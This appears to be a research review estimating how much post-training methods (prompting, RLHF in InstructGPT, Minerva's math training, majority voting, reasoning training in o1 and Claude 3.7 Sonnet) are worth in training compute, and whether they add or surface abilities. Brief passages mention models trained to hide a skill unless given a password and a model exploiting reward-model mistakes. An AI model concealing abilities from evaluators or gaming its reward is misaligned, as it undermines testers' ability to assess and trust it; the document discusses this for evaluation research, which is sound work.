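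If MMLU had the same slope as MMLU-Pro, the scores that Su and colleagues found for GPT-4o would imply that changing the separator between examples from "?" to "@" raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by about 350. That is absurd, because the separator doesn't change the model's training.

The definition of the gain assumes that the tester measures the plain and enhanced models the same way and that only the enhancement differs. Some prompts, such as a request for written reasoning, do enhance a model, but a change that only helps the scoring program find the model's answer does not benefit the user.

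Sadjoli and colleagues give an example of the latter from GSM8K. Model D correctly worked out that a man had 91 trees left, but ended its reply with "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number, 10, and marked the answer wrong. The tuned prompt asked for the final answer at the end of the reply, and the same reasoning then counted as correct. Model D's score on GSM8K rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, and an unknown part of that rise came from replies like this one.

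### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

Testers can justify either giving every model the same simple prompt or looking for the best prompt for each model.

A standard prompt shows how well different models handle the same ordinary request. It is cheap to run, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. HELM's creators chose simple prompts partly to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations", as Aali and colleagues quote them. But the same prompt may still give one model an advantage because it happens to suit that model's training. A standard prompt that leaves no room for reasoning is also a poor measure of models that people normally use with reasoning.

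Testing each model with the best prompt found for it shows what the model can do when someone tunes the prompt. Safety testers checking for dangerous skills need to know this, and so does a company choosing a model for one task, since it will tune the prompt before using the model. But the result depends on how long the tester searched for prompts, and there may always be a better one that nobody tried.

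This policy is fair only if every model gets the same effort. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested the effect of unequal effort on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. One public leaderboard lets developers choose their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt changed the rankings, even though the others kept their default prompts and none was given a bad one. Papers on reinforcement learning can create the same problem by comparing a carefully tested new model with a badly prompted baseline.

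Forecasters can use scores from standard prompts or from the best of many prompts, as long as they don't mix the two. If a scaling curve uses standard prompts and the enhanced score uses the best of many, the measured gain will include the effect of the prompt search. A tester can avoid this by running the same search, with the same budget, on the plain and enhanced models, and by choosing prompts using questions that aren't in the final test.

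Sclar and colleagues recommend publishing the range of scores over several plausible formats instead of a single figure, and Aali and colleagues want leaderboards to report scores from several prompts. Sclar and colleagues' search program estimated the range for GPT-3.5 over 320 formats for less than $10 per task by testing the most promising formats on more questions and the rest on only a few.

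## Fine-tuning in InstructGPT and Minerva

The two highest gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey, both in the thousands, were for InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and Minerva, which Google trained on mathematical and scientific text. Both models improved a great deal, but the figures are so large mainly because of how the survey multiplied and extrapolated the results.

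### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned to continue text from the web, where a writing assignment may well be part of a list. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote a story.

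The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, hired about 40 contractors, and fine-tuned each model in three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The model learned to predict these responses token by token, as in pre-training.
2. **Training a reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses. A separate 6-billion-parameter model learned to score responses so that the preferred one in each pair scored higher. Its loss for a pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred response, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability. A lead of 1 means that a contractor should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.
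3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote 256,000 responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting far from the supervised model, since it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model serves the same purpose as an answer key in reasoning training.

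Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for that prompt. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 without the prompt and 71% with GPT-3 using it.

The choice of data mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples from each. Both datasets are collections of benchmark tasks phrased as instructions. Contractors rated these two models below the one trained only on the first step's 13,000 prompts. Classification and question answering, which are common in benchmarks, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about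 57%.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that this fine-tuning took about 0.3% as much compute as pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report higher figures: 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day) for the supervised model and 60 for the final one, together about 1.8% of GPT-3's 3,640. Most of the difference probably comes from the third step, where the team mixed in eight passages of ordinary web text for every response so that the model wouldn't get worse at other tasks. If each passage filled the model's 2,048-token window, they totaled 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of GPT-3's pre-training data. Fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter model took an even larger share of its pre-training compute, because the reward model that scored its responses was more than four times its size.

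### Where the gain of 3,900 comes from

Davidson and colleagues estimated the combined gain from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF by multiplying two lower bounds. Supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase did. Training compute for GPT-3 models is proportional to their size, so the combined gain is equivalent to more than a 3,900-fold (30 × 130) increase in training compute.

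Taken literally, the result means that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT would match a well-prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters. The multiplication assumes that supervised fine-tuning would still be worth a factor of 30 at sizes far above 175 billion parameters, where there are no data. The direct comparison, between the smallest InstructGPT and the largest GPT-3, supports a factor of more than about 130. The method also doesn't determine how many gains to multiply together. The few-shot prompt improved on plain GPT-3 by more than a 130-fold increase in size did, and including it would raise the total to about 500,000.

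The other problem is that the measure is human preference, which InstructGPT was trained to satisfy. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate overly optimistic for this reason. Ouyang and colleagues did show that the model hadn't just learned the tastes of its 40 contractors. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But unlike GPT-3, InstructGPT was trained to do what a prompt asks. A larger GPT-3 is better at predicting web text, so it may respond to a story assignment by predicting more assignments. The scaling curve is therefore close to flat, which inflates the estimated gain.

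The gains were much less consistent on standard benchmarks. The survey gives a figure of more than 130 on three of them, because the 1.3-billion InstructGPT beat the 175-billion GPT-3. Two of the three test summarising, one with news articles and the other with Reddit posts. The figure for the third, TruthfulQA, is doubtful because Ouyang and colleagues found that the 1.3-billion InstructGPT did slightly worse on it than plain GPT-3 of the same size. If the small InstructGPT still beat the 175-billion GPT-3 on the same scoring, then the plain small model must have done so too, and the rule would give a gain of more than 130 for no fine-tuning.

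On many other benchmarks, InstructGPT showed no gain. It did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, and on translation from French to English. Mixing web text into the training reduced these losses but did not remove them. No single figure can describe the effect of this fine-tuning, because its gain was 3,900 on one measure and less than 1 on others.

### Minerva's cleaned data

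Software that cleans web pages for training often strips out mathematical symbols and formatting, which can make a formula meaningless. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) developed a process that kept formulas intact. They used it to collect 17.5 billion tokens of web pages with mathematical content, and added 21 billion tokens of scientific papers. PaLM had not been pre-trained on any of this text. They then continued training all three sizes of PaLM on it, along with a little general text, and called the resulting models Minerva.

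Minerva still learned by predicting the next token, so its fine-tuning was closer to extra pre-training on better data than to InstructGPT's training on demonstrations. The table gives percentage scores on four tests. The third is the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and the fourth is a set of 272 problems from university science and mathematics courses.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU science | University courses |
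|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1 | 16.2 | 35.6 | 7.7 |
| Minerva 8B, majority voting | 25.4 | 28.4 | 43.4 | 12.5 |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4 | 33.0 | 39.1 | 5.9 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 12.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 7.1 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 17.6 |
| Minerva 540B, majority voting | 50.3 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 30.8 |

On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1% and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 8.8%, so the gain is more than 540/8, or about 67. Davidson and colleagues give the same bound for the university problems, but Minerva's lead there was only 0.6 points, or about two problems.

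The survey estimates that the extra training used about 10% as much compute as pre-training, based on chip-hours for the largest model. Measured in tokens, the extra training was 3% of pre-training for the 540-billion-parameter model, 14% for the 62-billion one and 21% for the 8-billion one. The 8-billion model, which gives the bound of 67, therefore had the most fine-tuning relative to its pre-training. Even if we count that fine-tuning as part of its compute, PaLM 540B used about 50 times as much, so the result on MATH still holds.

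The improvement doesn't seem to come from memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high confidence and searched the web pages for them. None of the 250 closest matches contained the same question. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 solved problems, and accuracy did not clearly fall. Discarding the model's solutions that resembled the official ones made little difference to its score.

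Further fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems significantly improved PaLM but didn't improve Minerva, so these two enhancements overlap.

### Majority voting

With majority voting, a model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program submits the most common final answer. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%. One attempt will probably be wrong, but over 64 attempts the right answer will usually be the most common. Voting helps because a problem typically has many possible wrong answers and few right ones. It fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the problem right.

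Generating 256 solutions to each MATH problem raised the score of Minerva's 8-billion-parameter model from 14.1% to 25.4% and that of its 62-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 43.4%. Generating 64 solutions gave 97% of the accuracy that very large numbers did. Generating 64 with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as generating one of the same length with the 540-billion-parameter model.

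The 62-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in at least one of 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems, about twice the share that voting got right. Some of these attempts had faulty reasoning and were right by luck. After checking a sample by hand, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model could solve more than 68% of the problems with sound reasoning. The model could therefore solve many problems that neither a single attempt nor a vote got right.

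### Why a straight line gives a gain of a million

The gain on MATH was at least 67. Davidson and colleagues estimated its size by fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of training compute. They got a gain of 1,700 for Minerva's training and 1,200,000 with majority voting. On GSM8K, the same method gives 5 without majority voting and 6 with it.

Most of that difference comes from PaLM's scores. The extra training raised the 8-billion model's score by almost the same amount on both tests, 12.6 points on MATH and 12.1 on GSM8K. But tenfold compute added only about 4 points to PaLM's score on MATH, compared with about 29 on GSM8K. A rough calculation from the smallest and largest PaLM gives

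10^(12.6/4) ≈ 1,400 on MATH and 10^(12.1/29) ≈ 2.6 on GSM8K.

The figure of 1,200,000 also depends on extending the line far beyond the data. The three PaLM models differ in compute by a factor of about 67 at most. The estimate assumes that the same slope would continue up to a model with nearly 20,000 times the compute of the largest one. PaLM's scores on MATH, between 1.5% and 8.8%, are also near the slow bottom of the S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute instead adds a constant amount to the log-odds of a correct answer, PaLM's results imply much smaller gains on MATH:

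| Minerva 8B | MATH, straight line | MATH, S-curve | GSM8K, straight line | GSM8K, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 1,700 | ~200 | 5 | ~6 |
| With majority voting | 1,200,000 | ~1,100 | 6 | ~15 |

The choice of curve changes whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size. With the straight line, the gain on MATH from Minerva's training rises from about 1,400 for the 8-billion-parameter model to over a million for the 540-billion-parameter one. With the S-curve, it falls from about 200 to about 40. Davidson and colleagues say that some of the fitted figures look implausibly high and that the straight line probably doesn't describe how scores rise.

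An S-curve through three points isn't reliable either, and both curves only describe training on more of PaLM's original data. Olmo 3's base model was trained with less than half of PaLM 540B's compute and scored 43.8 on MATH, though on a different test suite. If the straight line held, PaLM would have needed hundreds of millions of times its compute to match that score. Olmo 3's training included selected mathematics, and suitable data can evidently improve scores more than a huge amount of extra compute on unsuitable data would. The gain of 1,200,000 is best read as a sign that PaLM's training data were badly suited to MATH.

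### An early view of later abilities

If fine-tuning lets a small model do what only a larger model can do without it, researchers could fine-tune current models to predict what future models will be able to do from a prompt alone. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using benchmarks where models score no better than chance until they have had a certain amount of pre-training.

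The experiments used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including versions saved partway through pre-training. The researchers tested each version with a few-shot prompt, then fine-tuned it on the task and tested it again. On GSM8K and MMLU, scores began to rise in weaker models with fine-tuning than with prompting. Fine-tuning on more examples moved this point to still weaker models.

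To turn this into a forecast, they described the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score of models that can't yet do the task, A is how steeply the score then rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through the formula E = k × (log D)^α + C. They fitted these formulas to fine-tuned versions of weak models, then set D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The result is a forecast of when prompting alone will start to work.

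The forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks tested. In the best cases, it worked using only models with a quarter of the compute at which prompting began to succeed. This factor of 4 is how far ahead, in compute, the forecast worked. It isn't the compute-equivalent gain from fine-tuning, because the shift from fine-tuning was measured in loss.

A safety tester could use the same method to check whether the next, larger model is likely to have a dangerous skill. Someone would first have to write suitable training examples, although a few hundred may be enough. The evidence comes from benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded, so a forecast for a skill that no model has yet shown would be harder to check.

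### Does fine-tuning surface an ability or add one?

Snell and colleagues' results have two possible explanations. The weak models may already have had some of the skill but not used it reliably, so that fine-tuning only brought it out. Or they may have lacked the necessary knowledge or method and learned it from the new examples.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why it matters for safety whether fine-tuning unlocks a skill or teaches a new one. Someone with little data and compute may be able to unlock a skill that a model already has, while teaching a missing skill takes more information. The untuned model scores low in both cases, so evaluators can't distinguish them by testing it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal a skill only when given a password. In *The Elicitation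 Game*, they report that fine-tuning was the best of the methods they tried for recovering the skill without the password.

What a model "could already do" is hard to define exactly, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability and so could in principle write any proof or program. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count only what a model can produce within a practical budget for sampling and search. Under this definition, fine-tuning elicits an ability if it makes outputs already within that budget more likely, and creates one if it brings new outputs within the budget.

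They use a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of a response y is

q(y) = p(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where p(y) is its original probability, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula only reweights what the model could already write, but the reweighting can be drastic. Suppose the model originally gives a good response a probability of 0.1% and a bad one 50%. The good response overtakes the bad one once its reward is higher by β × ln 500, or about 6.2β. InstructGPT's training used a β of 0.02, so a lead of about 0.12 would be enough, which means a response that contractors prefer only 53% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum. Still, a rare behaviour can become the usual one without the model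 learning anything new.

Li and Liu conclude that the type of training doesn't determine whether a model gains a new ability or surfaces one it already had. Supervised fine-tuning can add an ability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only surface one if the penalty is strong. Their argument is conceptual, and the answer depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Minerva's 62-billion-parameter model solved 27.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and probably over 68% in 256. If fine-tuning raised its single-attempt score to 60%, the whole gain could count as surfacing when 256 attempts are allowed, but much of it would count as new ability when only one is allowed.

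Another approach is to measure how little training is enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to 50% of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. A complex skill seems unlikely to fit in so little space, so the model must already have had most of it. The 50% figure describes the most favourable cases.

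Donoway and colleagues measure the information that a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer, in bits. A surprising answer has a high loss. They add up these losses over the first pass through the data, then subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (sum of the losses before each update) − n × (final test loss),

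where n is the number of training examples.

For example, suppose two models train on 1,000 examples, and both start with a loss of 4 bits per example and finish at 1. The first model's loss drops to 1 after only ten examples, so it absorbs at most 10 × 3 = 30 bits. It probably needed only to learn which of its existing skills to use. The second model's loss falls steadily over the whole run and averages 2.5, so it absorbs about 1,000 × 1.5 = 1,500 bits. If the answers were random coin flips, this estimate would be about zero, because nothing the model learned would help with new examples.

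Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and that one solved question can be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. They also warn that models quickly learn the format of an answer, which can look like the start of a new skill, so they recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training procedure, which researchers need to hold fixed when they compare tasks. The paper supports its argument with simplified mathematical models. *Bits That Count*, a later set of experiments, found the expected difference in language models. When training brought out an existing ability, a few bits from one example were often enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

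Nobody seems to have calculated this measure for InstructGPT, but other evidence suggests that its fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. GPT-3 could already answer a question about a piece of code about half the time, and InstructGPT did so more reliably although its fine-tuning data contained very little code. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in other languages, although over 96% of that data was English. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, which can't have taught it much, reduced InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%, which removed about half of InstructGPT's advantage in log-odds.

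It is less clear whether Minerva's fine-tuning taught the model new mathematics or drew out what PaLM already knew. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on a further 164 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and science that PaLM hadn't seen, so it could have learned new facts and methods. But PaLM may also have known more mathematics than its single attempts showed. Giving the original PaLM 256 attempts at each MATH problem, and checking the reasoning behind its correct answers, would show how much of Minerva's improvement PaLM could already match.

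## Reasoning training in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In reasoning training, developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT to write responses that people preferred. They also let the model write at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic followed in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose users can turn long reasoning on or off and limit its length. Both scored far higher on mathematics and science tests than the models their developers probably built them from. The improvement seems to be about as large as a tenfold increase in training compute would produce, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the training and how much from the longer answers.

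### The training loop

The developer starts with problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the solutions differ. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong.

In GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, the training software then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right one scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software updates the parameters to make the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. The updated model attempts the next batch of problems, and the loop repeats.

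Because the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess earns full credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the training can still favour sound reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41. Solutions with sound reasoning earn on average 0.49 more than this, and those with faulty reasoning 0.21 less. Whatever the numbers, sound reasoning earns an above-average reward provided that it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning.

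If solutions in which the model checks its steps or tries a second method are right more often, the training updates make them more common, and the typical solution gets longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length. The developer only has to set a high token limit.

When the solutions in a group are all correct or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the basic loop needs problems that the model already solves sometimes but not always.

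### An estimate of the gain

In August 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pre-training compute to match o1 at its highest reasoning setting.

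The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet treats it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The range is wide partly because the gain varies by benchmark. With a limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens, Claude's gain on a mock version of the AIME competition was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond. The ranking of benchmarks by gain also differs between models. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, whereas Claude gained more on MATH Level 5.

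The method requires a pair of models that differ only in their reasoning training, and outsiders can't be sure that any such pair exists. OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case the estimate for o3 would include any other improvements between those two models. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which supports the pairing. For Claude, Ho and Berg's only evidence was that Anthropic called 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning off, an "upgraded version" of 3.5 Sonnet, and an upgrade could include much more than reasoning training.

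DeepSeek published more about its models, but DeepSeek-V3 is no better a baseline for R1. V3 had already been trained on the output of an earlier reasoning model, so comparing it with R1 would miss part of the gain from reasoning training. There were also too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve.

Another problem probably makes the estimates too low. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute. Plotting their scores against compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute, so the curve rises too steeply and reaches o1's score at too little compute. Contaminated test questions and the small number of models add errors that could make the estimates too high or too low.

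The improvement was unusually broad for a post-training enhancement. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had results from suitable pairs, and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. The benchmarks without improvement included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. However, benchmarks mostly consist of questions with clear right answers, which are the easiest to use for reasoning training, so the share of ordinary work that benefits could well be smaller than 90%. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, the first public version of o1, was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

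### Training gains and length gains

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long reasoning, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Ho and Berg attributed the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without long reasoning to training, and the further improvement with long reasoning to longer answers. The two gains were roughly equal. If the total gain is a factor of 10, an even split means a factor of about 3.2 from each, because the factors multiply.

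In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the same data and got a very different split. Ho and Berg had noted that 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with long reasoning off. Their figure for training therefore includes some of the benefit of longer answers.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared the models at equal length instead. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, which gave roughly a straight line. He then extended the line down to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The distance between the line and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line. These are his results, in percentage points:

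| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The extra tokens explain most of the disagreement. On MATH Level 5, answers about 30 times as long added 28 points, or 5.7 points per doubling. At that rate, 3.7 Sonnet without long reasoning should have gained 6 to 9 points from its slightly longer answers, on top of the 6 points from training. That would put it 12 to 15 points ahead of 3.5 Sonnet, out of a total improvement of 34 points. Ho and Berg's method would attribute all 12 to 15 points to training, which is between a third and just under half of the total improvement.

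The split also depends on the unit, since Ho and Berg divide a multiple of compute and Ord divides benchmark points. The mock AIME result is the most sensitive to this choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored so low on it that a straight line is probably the wrong shape, and an S-shaped curve would make the split less extreme. Ord tried such curves and still found that longer answers contributed much more than training did.

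If the total gain were 10 on every benchmark and scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the gain from training at equal response length would be 1.5 on MATH, 2.4 on GPQA Diamond and 1.2 on the mock AIME, based on Ord's figures. An even split between training and longer responses would put it at 3.2. A forecaster estimating how much the model improved for the same running cost should therefore use a figure well below 10.

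The other 28 points on MATH required both the training and the extra tokens. As Ord says, the training taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The data contain no answers of that length from 3.5 Sonnet, so they don't show how much it would have gained from writing more. How many of the points are credited to the training and how many to the tokens depends on which one the analyst adds first. Ord's split is the right one for working out who pays, because developers pay for the training once and for the tokens with every answer.

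Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest reasoning uses about 30 times as much inference compute as a short answer from 3.5 Sonnet. A model with ten times 3.5 Sonnet's training compute, with the increase split evenly between parameters and data, would use about 3.2 times as much compute per token, and so about 3.2 times as much for a short answer. Reasoning at this length therefore saves training compute but uses nine or ten times as much inference compute as the larger model would.

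Later models may extend the trend. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models keep improving with extra tokens well beyond the amount they used in training, while others benefit only up to that amount. For models that keep improving, the gain measured at one token limit could be far below the gain at a higher one.

### Whether reasoning training adds ability

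Even when outputs are the same length, a higher score could mean that training added an ability, letting the model solve new problems, or only surfaced one, letting it solve familiar problems more reliably. To test which is true, researchers have given the original model many attempts at each problem.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once, which is 92% when p is 1% and k is 256. A model that solves each problem 1% of the time therefore scores nearly as well on pass@256 as one that always solves them, so the measure is useful for finding what a model can do at all.

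In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reasoning training, varying the number of attempts allowed at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each of the university problems on which Google had tested Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the original couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already reach more efficiently, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

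They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions beat its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given. Examples from a stronger model can evidently add something that training with rewards alone did not.

A model given many attempts at a problem can get it right by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program choosing numbers at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning to be correct too. By that standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

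This weakens the case but doesn't settle it. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing probably matters much more on AIME than elsewhere.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a better explanation of why the curves cross. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO. On MATH-500, its score with one attempt rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. Most training updates go to problems that the model has already solved at least once in eight attempts. More practice on these problems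 can't noticeably raise the model's chance of solving them within 256 attempts, but it concentrates the model on a few approaches, which can stop it from finding solutions to other problems.

Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. It stopped solving a larger number of others, so the overall score fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, by making the failed solutions less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Stopping training early also helped pass@256. From the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems, the average score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

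A success after 256 failures could still be luck, or a very rare solution becoming more common. To rule out both explanations, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They marked a solution correct only if every step was right.

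On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the score with one attempt but never with 128 attempts. When the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the models had seen before, the score with 128 attempts rose on longer problems too, by as much as 42 points. Training on problems that were far too hard did not produce these gains. Earlier studies mostly used school mathematics and programming, which pre-training already covers well, so they may have tested reinforcement learning where it helps least.

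*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rare solution has to succeed before reinforcement learning picks it up. Small models learned a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures a hammer is the better choice. When the pre-training games showed that switch in one of every 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch rarer still. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the one-in-232 level. A run had an even chance of learning the switch once it could expect about 35 groups in which at least one attempt succeeded by switching.

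The number 35 comes from models with about 10 million parameters and may not apply to large ones. But the result shows that a model may seem unable to learn something only because training stopped too soon, and most of the academic studies used far less reinforcement learning than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient scoring rule, so better formatting can't explain all of the gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the usual pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, with the trained version ahead when given few attempts and the original ahead when given many,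 though it tested only 30 problems.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (*Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make three small models favour answers to which they already assigned high probability, without checking whether those answers were correct. This produced limited gains on mathematics, and adding rewards for correct answers produced much larger ones. Reasoning training must therefore do more than make a model favour its likely answers, although the models may already have been able to produce the correct answers.

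The strongest evidence for new ability comes from long tasks. *KARL* (2026) trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, as an agent. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are few by Yue and colleagues' standards, but an agent's task may need many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time will complete about one attempt in 70,000. At 98%, it will complete more than a third of its attempts, a difference so large that the distinction between reliability and ability matters little in practice.

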